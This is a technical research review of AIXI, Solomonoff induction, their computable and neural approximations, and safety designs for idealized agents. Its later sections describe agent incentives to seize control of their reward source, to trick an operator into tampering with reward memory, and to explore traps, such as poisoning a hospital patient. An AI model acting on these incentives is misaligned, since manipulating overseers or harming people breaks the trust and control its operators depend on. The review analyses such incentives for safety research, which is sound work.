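Suppose the agent has followed π so far. The punishing environment and the ordinary mixture have given the same probability to everything it has seen, so their weights remain in the ratio of 1 to ε. The posterior weight of the punishing environment therefore stays at 1/(1 + ε) for as long as the agent follows π. With ε = 0.01, the agent assigns 99% probability to being punished forever if it deviates, and following π gives it no evidence against this.

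Now compare the agent's options. If it continues with π, the two parts of the mixture agree, and the expected value is whatever ξ predicts for π. If it deviates, the punishing environment contributes nothing, and the rest of the mixture contributes at most its own weight:

value of deviating ≤ ε/(1 + ε) < ε

Whenever π's expected value under ξ exceeds ε, following π is therefore the only optimal action. If π is to do nothing and ε = 0.01, the agent will do nothing as long as it expects this to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward. If the punishment doesn't exist, a single deviation would refute the dogma, but the agent has no reason to risk one.

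While the agent follows π, ξ′ and ξ give identical forecasts, so Solomonoff's error bound applies to both. The difference between their universal machines can also be tiny. With ε = 0.01, a seven-bit interpreter is enough to run the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic one. Those seven bits hardly affect the total error of Solomonoff induction, but they can determine everything AIXI does. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI cannot have an invariance theorem.

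As a result, the dogmatic agent can do worse than random guessing. Suppose it earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. This policy earns an average of one third per bit, well above ε, so the agent sticks to it even though random guessing would earn an average of one half. The agent can similarly get stuck on any slot machine that pays a little.

Their second construction, the indifference prior, applies to agents that care about only a fixed number of steps, m. Suppose there are two actions. The new universal machine reads m extra bits at the start of each program, one for each of the agent's first m actions, and swaps an action for the other one if its bit is 1. All m-bit strings have equal weight, so each action is equally likely to reach the environment unchanged or swapped. The agent expects the same rewards whatever it does, so every policy is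 optimal and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

The indifference prior seems unnatural because its machine has no programs of m bits or fewer. One could try to exclude bad priors by allowing only machines that can run a reference machine's programs through a short interpreter, and vice versa. Leike and Hutter reply that the problem then becomes how to choose the reference machine. The restriction also wouldn't exclude a dogmatic prior for a simple policy such as doing nothing, because the interpreters in both directions can be short.

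These results undermine the earlier claims that AIXI is optimal. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property, even one that always does nothing. If policy B beats policy A in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment leads up to this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if A's action is taken and 0 forever otherwise. B does worse than A in that environment, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment.

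Another measure, Legg-Hutter intelligence, averages a policy's value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. AIXI has the highest score by definition if the measure and the agent use the same machine. If they use different machines, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum, while an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI is therefore the best agent only relative to a chosen prior.

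### Forcing the agent to explore

Asymptotic optimality has the advantage that it doesn't depend on a prior, and researchers have found agents that achieve it. Lattimore and Hutter first showed that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Putnam's argument against computable predictors also applies here. For any such policy, one can write an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy is about to choose.

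Weak optimality can also be impossible for very patient agents. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal under one discount function, which makes the effective horizon grow in proportion to the agent's age. An agent of age t would repeatedly have to explore for about t steps in a row to find rewards that appear only after long persistence, and this much exploration keeps its average performance below optimal. With geometric discounting, the horizon is constant, and they construct an uncomputable agent that is weakly optimal. It explores in random bursts that become rarer and longer.

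Later agents combine Bayesian learning with additional exploration:

| Agent | How it explores | Guarantee in computable environments |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Only when this raises expected reward | None in general |
| BayesExp | Whenever the expected information gain exceeds a shrinking threshold | Weak asymptotic optimality, if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | Draws an environment from the posterior and acts as if it were true | The expected gap tends to zero |
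| Inq | More often when it expects to learn more | Strong asymptotic optimality, if the horizon is bounded |

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal, and for some years strong optimality seemed impossible for any agent. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, a strongly optimal agent that the proof doesn't cover because it chooses at random when to explore. The paper leaves open whether any agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal.

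Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) analysed the simplest of these repairs in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. Their agent draws one environment at random according to the posterior weights, follows the best policy for it over one effective horizon, and then draws again. If the drawn environment predicts higher rewards than the agent receives, the shortfall counts as evidence against it. If it predicts rewards that are too low, the agent may learn nothing, but the true environment keeps some weight and will come up in a later draw. Eventually, nearly all the environments the agent draws have optimal policies that are also close to optimal in the true environment.

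The theorem gives no convergence rate, and Leike and colleagues think a concrete one is probably impossible for such a large class. Their agent can also go on making mistakes forever. In one environment they describe, it loses reward by taking the same detour infinitely often, although less and less frequently.

Exploration can also lose a lot of reward where a Bayesian agent would settle for a good option. Suppose a casino has 1,001 slot machines. The first always pays 0.99, one of the others always pays 1, and the remaining 999 pay nothing. A Bayesian agent with γ = 0.9 that maximizes expected reward stays with the first machine and loses 10 units over 1,000 steps compared with the best choice. Thompson sampling never draws a world in which the first machine is best, so it tries the others until it finds the one that pays 1. Leike and colleagues estimate that it loses about 500 units.

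They also prove a result about regret, which here means the total reward an agent loses compared with following the best policy from the beginning. Unlike asymptotic optimality, regret includes the reward lost by falling into a trap. Thompson sampling's average regret per step tends to zero, but only if the environment is recoverable, meaning that an agent that has behaved as badly as possible for a long time can still regain almost all of the value by switching to the best policy. With geometric discounting, this condition is very demanding because recovery must become faster and faster over time. The regret theorem gives no convergence rate either.

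Finite guarantees are possible for smaller classes of environments. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter study agents that act as if the most favourable environment still under consideration were the true one. For deterministic environments, they bound the number of steps at which the agent's value is more than a chosen amount below the optimum. Like Solomonoff's bound, this limits the number of bad steps but not when they happen.

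### Exploration leads into traps

Asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore them, since any trap might contain a hidden treasure. Cohen and colleagues later proved a formal version of this claim.

The theorem assumes that an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. It also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. The agent may still receive high rewards infinitely often, as long as it can't expect near-perfect ones over most of its horizon. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

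An event stays accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed computable plan, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues apply this definition to the agent's destruction. If destruction becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated, because a real-world agent with no means of destroying itself has usually lost most of its other powers.

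The proof first shows that the agent must carry out every plan infinitely often if the situation for it keeps recurring. Suppose the agent carries out such a plan nine times and never again. Consider an environment that is identical to the true one until the tenth attempt and pays the maximum reward forever afterwards. This environment is computable and fits all the agent's observations. If it were the real one, the agent could get a value of 1 by trying the plan a tenth time whenever the situation recurred, but its actual value would stay below 1. The agent would then not be asymptotically optimal in that environment, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any finite number of attempts.

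One of these plans has at least, say, a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried. The chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most 0.99^n, which falls below 1% after 459 attempts and tends to zero. For weakly optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result, which requires the dangerous situation to recur a positive fraction of the time. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything in the required sense, even if there is a heaven.

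Because the theorem holds for any event, it also covers harm to other people. An asymptotically optimal agent in a hospital that could poison a patient would eventually do so, unless it lost the opportunity first. Even if every previous poisoning had earned very low reward, the agent would still have to test whether the next one led to lasting high reward.

The theorem is about the limit, so it gives no time by which the 459 attempts will have happened, and an agent that explores less and less often might survive for longer than anyone would run it. Inaccessibility can also be harmless. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself, and an operator who deliberately removes dangerous options also makes the event inaccessible. We can still conclude that asymptotic optimality in all computable environments is the wrong target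 for an agent in a dangerous world, since an agent that fully achieves it can't leave a dangerous option alone forever. But we can't conclude that a particular exploring agent will soon meet with disaster.

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the difficulty by assuming ergodicity, which means that an agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. Cohen and colleagues argue that an algorithm built for one kind of noise may do only slightly worse with another, but an algorithm that assumes every mistake is reversible fails to account for the mistakes that matter most. They instead propose an agent that leaves exploration to a trusted mentor and only has to do as well as the mentor in the limit.

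From this point of view, AIXI's reluctance to explore looks like a virtue, and Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable behaviour. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would make it possible to fly, and deciding not to try. A reader of the blog post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* asked why Bayesian optimality shouldn't replace asymptotic optimality as the goal. The reply was that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior, so knowing only that an agent is Bayes-optimal gives us little idea of how much it will explore or learn.

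I think this exchange identifies the real difficulty.

A cautious prior can keep an agent out of traps, but another prior that is just as universal can make it do nothing or act dangerously, and the data the agent collects under its own policy may never show which kind of prior it has. Forced exploration removes the dependence on the prior, but it also makes the agent try the traps. To guarantee safety, a developer has to add an assumption about the world, the prior or a mentor, and an auditor then has to check that assumption.

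### AIXI as a theoretical limit

Leike and Hutter still allow that AIXI may serve as a "gold standard" for AI, if people treat it as relative to the choice of machine. One argument for keeping it is that a precise ideal can be wrong in informative ways. Hutter's conjecture about AIXI was exact enough for Orseau to refute it. Since AIXI has unlimited computing power by definition, the refutation shows that more computing power alone would not solve the problem of exploration. An experiment with a real agent could hardly establish that, because someone could always blame the agent's failure on its limited resources.

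Lattimore and Hutter give several reasons not to be discouraged by their negative results. Agents with access to true randomness may escape some of them. The environment that defeats a computable policy is also about as complex as the policy and works specifically against it, and the world is generally not adversarial in this way. They make an exception for environments that contain another learning agent, since each agent might then need to keep becoming more complex than the other, without end. AIXI is poorly suited to this case because its mixture contains only computable environments. A world that includes a second, incomputable AIXI is not among them, so realizability fails.

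They acknowledge that asymptotic behaviour is mathematically pleasant, but "in practise we usually care about more immediate behaviour". They expected that even defining intelligence formally in a way that reflects this would be hard.

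## Do programs that can be run inherit the guarantees of the uncomputable ideal?

Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI both need unlimited computation, so any working system has to replace them with a program that finishes. Some proposed replacements keep most of the theory but would need longer than the age of the universe to make one decision. Others run on an ordinary computer and have a finite error bound, but the bound is useful only if the much smaller class of theories they use describes the world well. Neural networks are by far the most capable replacements, but their guarantees still rest on assumptions that nobody can check for a real network.

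### Approximation from below

A computer can approximate M(x) by running every program of up to L bits for s steps and adding up the weights of those that have printed x by then, where a program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ). The sum never exceeds M(x), and it rises towards M(x) as L and s grow. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) uses such sums as a computable version of Solomonoff's mixture.

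It is hard to know how much the sum will still rise. Programs that have already printed something other than x can't add to it, but many others have printed too little to show whether they will. Some of them will print x after a trillion steps, and some will never print anything. Turing's result on the halting problem rules out a general method for telling them apart.

Forecasts are even less well behaved, because a forecast is a ratio of two such sums. Suppose that, in units of 2^(−20), the programs found so far that continue x with a 1 have a total weight of 3, and those that continue it with a 0 have a total weight of 1. The forecast for a 1 is 75%. If a slow 18-bit program, which has a weight of 4, now prints x followed by a 0, the forecast drops to 37.5%. The forecasts eventually settle, but no observation shows when they have.

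No program can compute an error bar that shrinks to zero for its approximations of M's forecasts. If one could, it could also compute those forecasts to any accuracy, which Putnam's argument rules out.

Language models don't avoid this problem. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) discusses a construction by Wan and Mei, who combine a trained language model with a coding scheme to define a family of programs. The total weight of these programs is a computable lower bound on M(x), and a better model can raise this bound. But the bound may stay well below M(x), since nobody has shown that the total weight of all other programs is negligible.

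*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI with an infinite horizon is not asymptotically computable, although *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) had described AIXI as "only asymptotically computable". AIXI must choose exactly the best action, and if two actions have nearly the same value, the one that looks better can keep changing as the estimates improve. An agent that accepts any action within a margin ε of the best can avoid this. Leike and Hutter construct one whose choices settle in the limit, but there is no computable bound on how long settling takes.

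### Searching through every short program

Hutter designed a computable agent, AIXItl, to perform at least as well as every program that has at most l bits and uses at most t steps per cycle. Each of these candidate programs outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that should follow. AIXItl first checks every string of a chosen length to see whether it proves that some candidate never overestimates this reward. In each cycle, it then runs all the candidates that have such a proof and takes the action with the highest estimate.

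The theorem about AIXItl is finite and explicit. No candidate with a short enough proof ever makes a higher claim than AIXItl, and each cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. If programs are limited to l = 100 bits, 2^l is about 1.3 × 10^30. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 steps per second would need about 40,000 years for a single cycle, even if every candidate finished in one step. If each candidate may use a billion steps, a cycle takes about 2,900 times the age of the universe. Even so, a limit of 100 bits, which is less than 13 bytes, is too short for almost any useful program.

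The proof search adds a one-time computation on the order of p² · 2^p steps for proofs of p bits. Hutter expects this to take much longer than running the candidates for any reasonable number of cycles. The search also excludes programs that act well but whose actions can't be justified by a short proof.

AIXItl's proofs resemble certificates in that a machine can check them and each concerns a particular program, but they are about value in the universal mixture. Under the dogmatic prior from the previous section, a candidate program that does nothing could have a correct proof and the highest claimed value, however badly it would perform in the real environment. Hutter called rigorous non-asymptotic bounds on value "the major theoretical challenge" for AIXI.

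*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) had already shown how to remove the factor 2^l. Its algorithm takes a precisely specified problem and searches for proofs that some other program solves it within some time limit, while running the program with the best limit found so far. Its running time is at most about five times that of the fastest program with a provable time limit, plus some additional terms. One of these is a constant that doubles with every bit of the required proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, the constant exceeds 10^301 steps. The supercomputer above would have completed fewer than 10^36 steps if it had been running since the Big Bang. Nobody knows the proof's length before finding it, so nobody can say in advance when the factor of five starts to matter.

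### Charging programs for their running time

A different approach changes the prior so that slow programs count for less. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first such "speed prior" in 2002. Daniel Filan, Leike and Hutter analysed it and a variant of their own in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016). In their variant, a program of ℓ bits that needs t steps to print x contributes 2^(−ℓ)/t to the weight of x.

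Dividing by t gives an error bound, which M lacks. After t steps, the programs that haven't yet printed x can together add at most 1/t to the total, because their weights 2^(−ℓ) add up to at most 1.

The loss bound also remains good. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints a sequence and needs n² steps for the first n bits. Its contribution alone limits the predictor's total log loss on those n bits to

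1,000 + 2 log₂ n

After a million bits, this is 1,040 bits, compared with 1,000 for Solomonoff's predictor. Filan and colleagues prove bounds with a similar logarithmic term for random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For Schmidhuber's original prior, they prove good prediction only for sequences without randomness.

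But computing these forecasts takes far too long. The error 1/t must be small compared with the prior probability of x, which can be around 2^(−n) when x has n bits. For ten bits, that means running programs for more than 1,000 steps. A program can read up to 1,000 bits in that time, so there may be 2^1,000 programs to try. In general, the running time is doubly exponential in n. Filan and colleagues reduce it to exponential when the sequence itself is computable in polynomial time, and they prove that neither speed prior is computable in polynomial time.

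*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, presents a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day as it finds more proofs. The probabilities act as prices in a market, and the algorithm sets them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited losses can make unlimited profits. This condition implies many attractive properties. For example, if a program can efficiently list a series of theorems, the algorithm learns to give them probabilities close to 1, even when their proofs are too long for it to have found yet.

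However, these properties hold only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days leaves the market a logical inductor, so a logical inductor's prices can be nonsense for the first trillion days. There is also no computable convergence rate that covers every statement. If there were, we could wait until a statement's probability was within one quarter of its limit and then check whether it was above one half. The limit is 1 for provable statements and 0 for refutable ones, so this test would separate the two kinds, and logicians have proved that no program can do that for arithmetic.

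### A smaller class with a bound that anyone can compute

Joel Veness and colleagues ran a much reduced version of AIXI on an ordinary computer in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). Their agent, MC-AIXI, plans by simulating a sample of possible futures instead of evaluating all of them, with more simulations for the actions that look promising. It predicts with a mixture over context trees instead of one over all computable theories.

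In a context tree, the most recent bits determine which biased coin produces the next bit. For example, a tree might use coin A after a 1, and coin B or C after a 0, depending on the bit before it. This tree has three leaves, one for each coin. There are 458,330 trees that use at most the last five bits. Context tree weighting, an algorithm that Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, computes the exact mixture over all these trees and all possible coin biases. Because the trees share branches, the algorithm updates only about six numbers for each new bit.

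MC-AIXI was not given the rules of its tasks. After tens of thousands to millions of steps of experience, it played at or near the optimal level in several small domains, including mazes, noughts and crosses, simplified poker and rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent. In a version of Pac-Man where it could observe only part of the maze, it learned to avoid walls and find food, but it did not reliably chase ghosts when it could eat them.

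The predictor has an explicit finite guarantee. Compare it with the best tree of k leaves, with that tree's coin biases chosen after all the data are known. For every sequence of n bits, where n is at least k, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the best tree by at most

(2k − 1) + (k/2) · log₂(n/k) + k bits

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the tree, and the rest is the number needed to learn k biases. With eight leaves and a million bits of data, the bound is 91 bits. Anyone can calculate this number before seeing any data, which is impossible with K(μ). If an eight-leaf tree generates the data, Pinsker's inequality implies that the expected number of steps on which the forecast is off by ten percentage points or more is at most about 3,100 out of the million, though we can't tell from the bound which steps those are.

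The runnable version gives up realizability, the assumption that the model class contains the true environment. Suppose a hospital's guardrail uses only the previous 100 bits, about 12 characters, and a patient's allergy appears a page earlier in the record. Every tree in the class ignores the allergy. The bound still holds, but it only ensures that the mixture does almost as well as the best tree, which would approve the dangerous drug.

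The guarantee also doesn't extend to MC-AIXI as a whole. Its planning method is certain to find the best action under the model only as the number of simulations tends to infinity, and it tests its predictions only on the actions it takes.

Restricting the class of theories seems to me the right way to get a computable bound, but the bound doesn't help with choosing the class. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19. The function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function that leaves every number unchanged fits these data, but so does a cubic that maps 0 to 9. Each belongs to a class of 361 functions in which it is the only one that fits. A guarantee based on the number of theories is equally good for both classes, but the learner predicts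 that 0 maps to 0 if it uses the first class and to 9 if it uses the second.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring a program's length relative to everything already available to the learner, such as the files on its computer. This can make the descriptions of useful theories much shorter, but the resulting predictor is still uncomputable.

There may also be a general reason why programs that can be run lose realizability. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models an agent as a computation inside its environment and shows that the environment always has more capacity than the agent. Such an agent has no room for a complete theory of a world that includes itself. It may still predict the part that matters for a decision very well, but someone has to show that what it leaves out doesn't affect the harm in question.

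### Training a network on the output of random programs

Neural networks can be used to avoid running the mixture. A predictor trained on sequences from many different sources has to infer from the beginning of each sequence which source produced it. The Bayesian mixture over the sources, weighted by how often they occur in training, achieves the lowest possible average log loss. Researchers call this approach amortized inference because the heavy computation happens during training, and each later prediction needs only a quick calculation.

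Grau-Moya and colleagues applied this idea to Solomonoff induction by training networks on the output of random programs. They wrote the programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and kept at most 256 symbols of output. The largest models were Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older architecture that reads a sequence one symbol at a time.

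Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the frequencies in data generated by random programs converge to Solomonoff's mixture as the number of samples and the limits on the programs grow. A network trained on this data also converges to the mixture if it can represent the mixture and training finds that representation. They call these two assumptions unrealistic and say they can't guarantee that their networks have Solomonoff's universality.

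The rest of the evidence is experimental. On 256-bit sequences from random context trees, the largest Transformers and LSTMs matched context tree weighting, the optimal predictor for such data. On 1,024-bit sequences, four times the training length, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs did better. On the output of random programs, every network had a lower loss than a rough upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor, calculated from the program that generated each sequence. Transformers trained on this output also became slightly more accurate on a separate set of algorithmic tasks.

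The context-tree experiment could measure inference error, the gap between the network and the exact Bayesian answer, because that answer was computable. This was impossible with random programs, where the exact answer is M's forecast, which cannot be computed. A network that beats a loose upper limit may still be far from M. The experiments therefore support the method where the class of theories is small, but provide much less evidence about universality.

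A later review, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), repeats that a network equals the mixture only with enough capacity and perfect optimization. It also cites a test of language models by Falck and colleagues. When the order of observations doesn't matter, a Bayesian's forecast should stay the same on average as it adds observations sampled from its own forecasts. Leading language models systematically violated this condition. Tests like this can show that a model is not an exact Bayesian, but a model that passes could still make large inference errors elsewhere.

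Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, suggest that training on internet-scale data may be a limited approximation of universal prediction that improves with scale. They write that the arguments for this view are incomplete and inconclusive, and that practical algorithms derived from AIXI remain elusive.

### How a tiny average error can hide a large one

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how much of the Bayesian guarantee an approximation keeps. Let η be the network's excess loss, meaning the number of bits by which its average total loss on training sequences exceeds that of the exact mixture. If a source has prior weight w, the network's total squared error on that source is at most

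1.1 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

For the exact mixture, the bound is ln(1/w). When η is only a thousandth of a bit over the whole sequence, the two compare as follows:

| Prior weight of the true source | Bound for the exact mixture | Bound for the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−10) | 6.9 | 12 |
| 2^(−20) | 13.9 | 1,172 |
| 2^(−30) | 20.8 | 1.18 million |

The large numbers reflect errors that can actually occur, not just a weakness of the proof. Take an opening string that has probability 2^(−30) under the mixture, and replace the network's next million predictions after that opening with coin flips. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, but only on about one sequence in a billion, so η rises by less than a thousandth of a bit. If the true source always produces this opening and then continues without any randomness, all million predictions are useless. Li and Teng show that errors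 of this order can occur for infinitely many computable sources.

The excess error, averaged over sources according to their prior weights, is at most η · ln 2, or 0.0007 in this example. A network can therefore have excellent average scores while failing completely on a rare source. For a guardrail, that rare source may be the theory under which an action is dangerous.

Developers can reduce this risk for dangers they know about. If 1% of the training data comes from a chosen family of sources, and η is again a thousandth of a bit for the new training mixture, the average excess error on that family is at most about 5.8, however rare the family was before. But developers have to choose the family in advance, and the error on individual sources within it can be higher than this average bound.

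The choice of universal machine also matters more than for the exact mixture. Changing the machine can multiply the effect of η by 4^c, where c is the number of bits needed to translate between the two machines. With c = 100, which Hutter considered a reasonable size, the factor is about 10^60.

To use these results to certify a system, a developer would need to know η. Calculating η requires the loss of the exact mixture, which nobody knows for internet text. Li and Teng also prove that the error due to limited training data falls exponentially with the number of training sequences, but the constants depend on the unknown mixture, and the paper doesn't give their values.

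### Bounds for the networks themselves

Other researchers look for simplicity in a network's weights, which developers often keep small during training by using weight decay. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) considers networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. As the Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f grows, the smallest total weight size such a network needs to compute f approaches a constant multiple of K(f)/log K(f). With suitably calibrated weight decay, the best possible result of training is therefore about as compressed as the single most probable theory under Solomonoff's prior.

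This theorem is about the best possible weights, which training may not find. Even if training found them, the network would correspond to a single best theory, and Poland and Hutter's error bound for that case grows exponentially with complexity. Musat also doubts that averaging over weights with a common prior, such as a bell curve, would approximate averaging over programs with the universal prior.

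*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) proves bounds for averages over many predictors. The first extends M's regret bound to a Bayesian mixture over all programs of a fixed length, with limits on time and memory. If the programs are 1,000 bits long and one of them predicts well, the mixture's total loss is at most 1,000 bits more than that program's. Over a million predictions, this averages to at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction. But computing the mixture directly would require running about 2^1,000 programs.

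The second bound replaces programs with the possible weight settings of a neural network. Pick a setting that predicts well, and find the fraction of all settings that give almost the same probabilities on every possible input. If the fraction is 2^(−C) and the log-probabilities may differ by up to ε bits, the extra loss over N predictions is at most

C + N · ε

With C = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and a million predictions, the bound is 2,000 bits. It still holds if the inputs in deployment differ from those in training, because the settings must agree on all inputs. If developers can exclude some inputs, C may be smaller.

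Bushnaq's proof applies to exact Bayesian averaging over weights, while ordinary training produces one setting of the weights. Nobody has measured C for a real network, and Bushnaq leaves open whether existing sampling methods could estimate it. It is also unknown which architectures would make averaging over weights nearly as good as averaging over programs with limited time and memory. Bushnaq suspects many would not, because the proof defines networks broadly enough to include families of polynomials. Architectures that can simulate a general computer are better candidates, but Bushnaq tried and failed to prove the result for Transformers that write out intermediate steps.

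## What did safety arguments for idealized agents establish?

Between 2019 and 2024, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and several co-authors tried to make agents with unlimited computing power safe by adding assumptions about the world, the prior or a mentor. Some of their theorems hold from the agent's first step, not only in the limit. But these theorems depend on prior weights that nobody knows for a real system.

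### An agent in a sealed room

An agent that maximizes its lifetime reward has a reason to seize control of whatever supplies the reward, and of anyone who might interfere. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes an agent called BoMAI, designed to remove this incentive. BoMAI works in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. BoMAI tries to maximize only the reward of the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends with zero reward for the remaining steps, so BoMAI's rewards for the episode are fixed by the time its actions can affect the outside world.

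BoMAI still has to learn this from data that may fit more than one theory. The reward could be the number the operator types, or it could be the number in a certain memory cell, which someone outside could alter later. Both theories make the same predictions unless someone tampers with the memory, but an agent that plans with the second has a reason to trick the operator into having the memory altered. Cohen and colleagues therefore give less prior weight to theories that need more memory to compute what happens during an episode. They assume that any accurate theory in which rewards depend on the outside world this way needs more memory than the true one.

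Under the safety theorem, as the memory penalty becomes more severe, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI always plans with a harmless theory from some episode onward. To use this result, an operator would have to know how severe the penalty must be and at which episode the guarantee begins, but the theorem specifies neither.

The memory assumption has some indirect support from a public leaderboard, where, among the better agents, those built for larger environments used more memory. But this evidence doesn't test theories about rewards and memory cells. Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI "wildly intractable" and give only informal reasons to expect good behaviour earlier on. They think it wouldn't know enough to make plans for the outside world until well after it had learned that opening the door ends the rewards.

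Cohen also presented the design in a 2019 forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued there that the theorem would hold even without special treatment of memory. Whenever the agent acts on the memory-cell theory, that theory and the true one predict different rewards, so the false theory loses weight and the agent can act on it only finitely often. An agent that learned by trying to tamper with its memory would therefore satisfy the theorem too. Christiano added that asymptotic safety is easier than it sounds if "nothing goes irreversibly wrong at any finite time".

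Cohen replied that the proof was meant not to rely on dangerous behaviour in the meantime. Christiano answered that this aim was stronger than what the theorem establishes, which seems correct. Cohen also considered letting a human mentor control all the early episodes, which could give BoMAI time to reject the memory-hungry theories. But BoMAI must also learn to predict the results of its own behaviour, and a longer mentoring period only delays that learning.

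Christiano and Cohen also discussed competitiveness, which Christiano defined as usefulness per unit of computation. If an agent becomes safe only by becoming hopelessly inefficient, its behavior in the limit is a poor guide to the agents people would run. BoMAI plans by exhaustive search, and the number of model evaluations this takes doubles with every step of the episode. Christiano would bet on a group of that many humans over BoMAI. Cohen agreed that safety and competitiveness should be analyzed together. A faster planning method could replace the exhaustive search, but someone would have to check that the safety result still held.

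### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves a guarantee that covers an agent's whole lifetime. The agent ranks its theories by posterior weight and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total, say 95%. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across these theories. If a mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the agent lets the mentor choose the action.

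Take any event E that has not happened yet, such as a hospital's first fatal overdose. The probability that the agent itself ever takes the action that first brings E about is at most

(1 − β) / w_E

Here w_E is the prior weight of a theory that matches the true world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Like the punishing environment that paralysed the dogmatic agent, this theory loses no weight relative to the truth until E happens. If β is high enough, the agent keeps taking the theory into account, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The designers don't have to define E, as long as a program could recognize it within certain time and memory limits.

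The bound is finite, but w_E depends on the unknown true world. If w_E were 2^(−100), a failure probability of at most 1% would require a β with at least 32 nines after the decimal point. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long period under the mentor could raise the true world's weight before the agent takes over. They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring tends to zero. Neither result has a convergence rate, so an operator could have a safe agent without knowing when it would stop needing constant help.

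The protection ends once E has happened, so a hospital with a previous fatal overdose would have to rely on the guarantee for some narrower event. The theorem also covers only the action that completes E. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses the higher-reward action more than half the time, and an observer eventually becomes 99% certain that the coin is not fair. The theorem still holds for a sufficiently pessimistic agent, because the mentor will probably take the action that makes the observer 99% certain.

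### An imitator that asks for help

An agent can also imitate a person instead of pursuing rewards. Earlier theory of imitation assumed that the learner could start again after a crash. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops this assumption. Its imitator has many models of how the demonstrator acts, and considers every model whose posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.

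Suppose one model assigns a 60% probability to the demonstrator prescribing drug A and 40% to drug B, and another model assigns the reverse. The imitator prescribes each drug with 40% probability and queries the demonstrator with the remaining 20%.

If the true model has prior weight w, then with probability at least 1 − α/w it is always among the models the imitator considers. In that case, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action itself than the demonstrator would be, so it has zero probability of choosing a dose that the demonstrator would never prescribe.

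An imitator that always asked would also be safe, so Cohen and colleagues need to show that it asks less and less. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and there are A possible actions, they prove that

E[θ_1³ + θ_2³ + …] ≤ A · (24/w + 12) / α³

This bound limits the sum of the cubes, not the number of questions. If θ_t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6, but the imitator would ask around 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stop. The bound also grows roughly like 1/w⁴ as w shrinks, because α has to be well below w, so doubling the number of equally weighted models multiplies it by 16.

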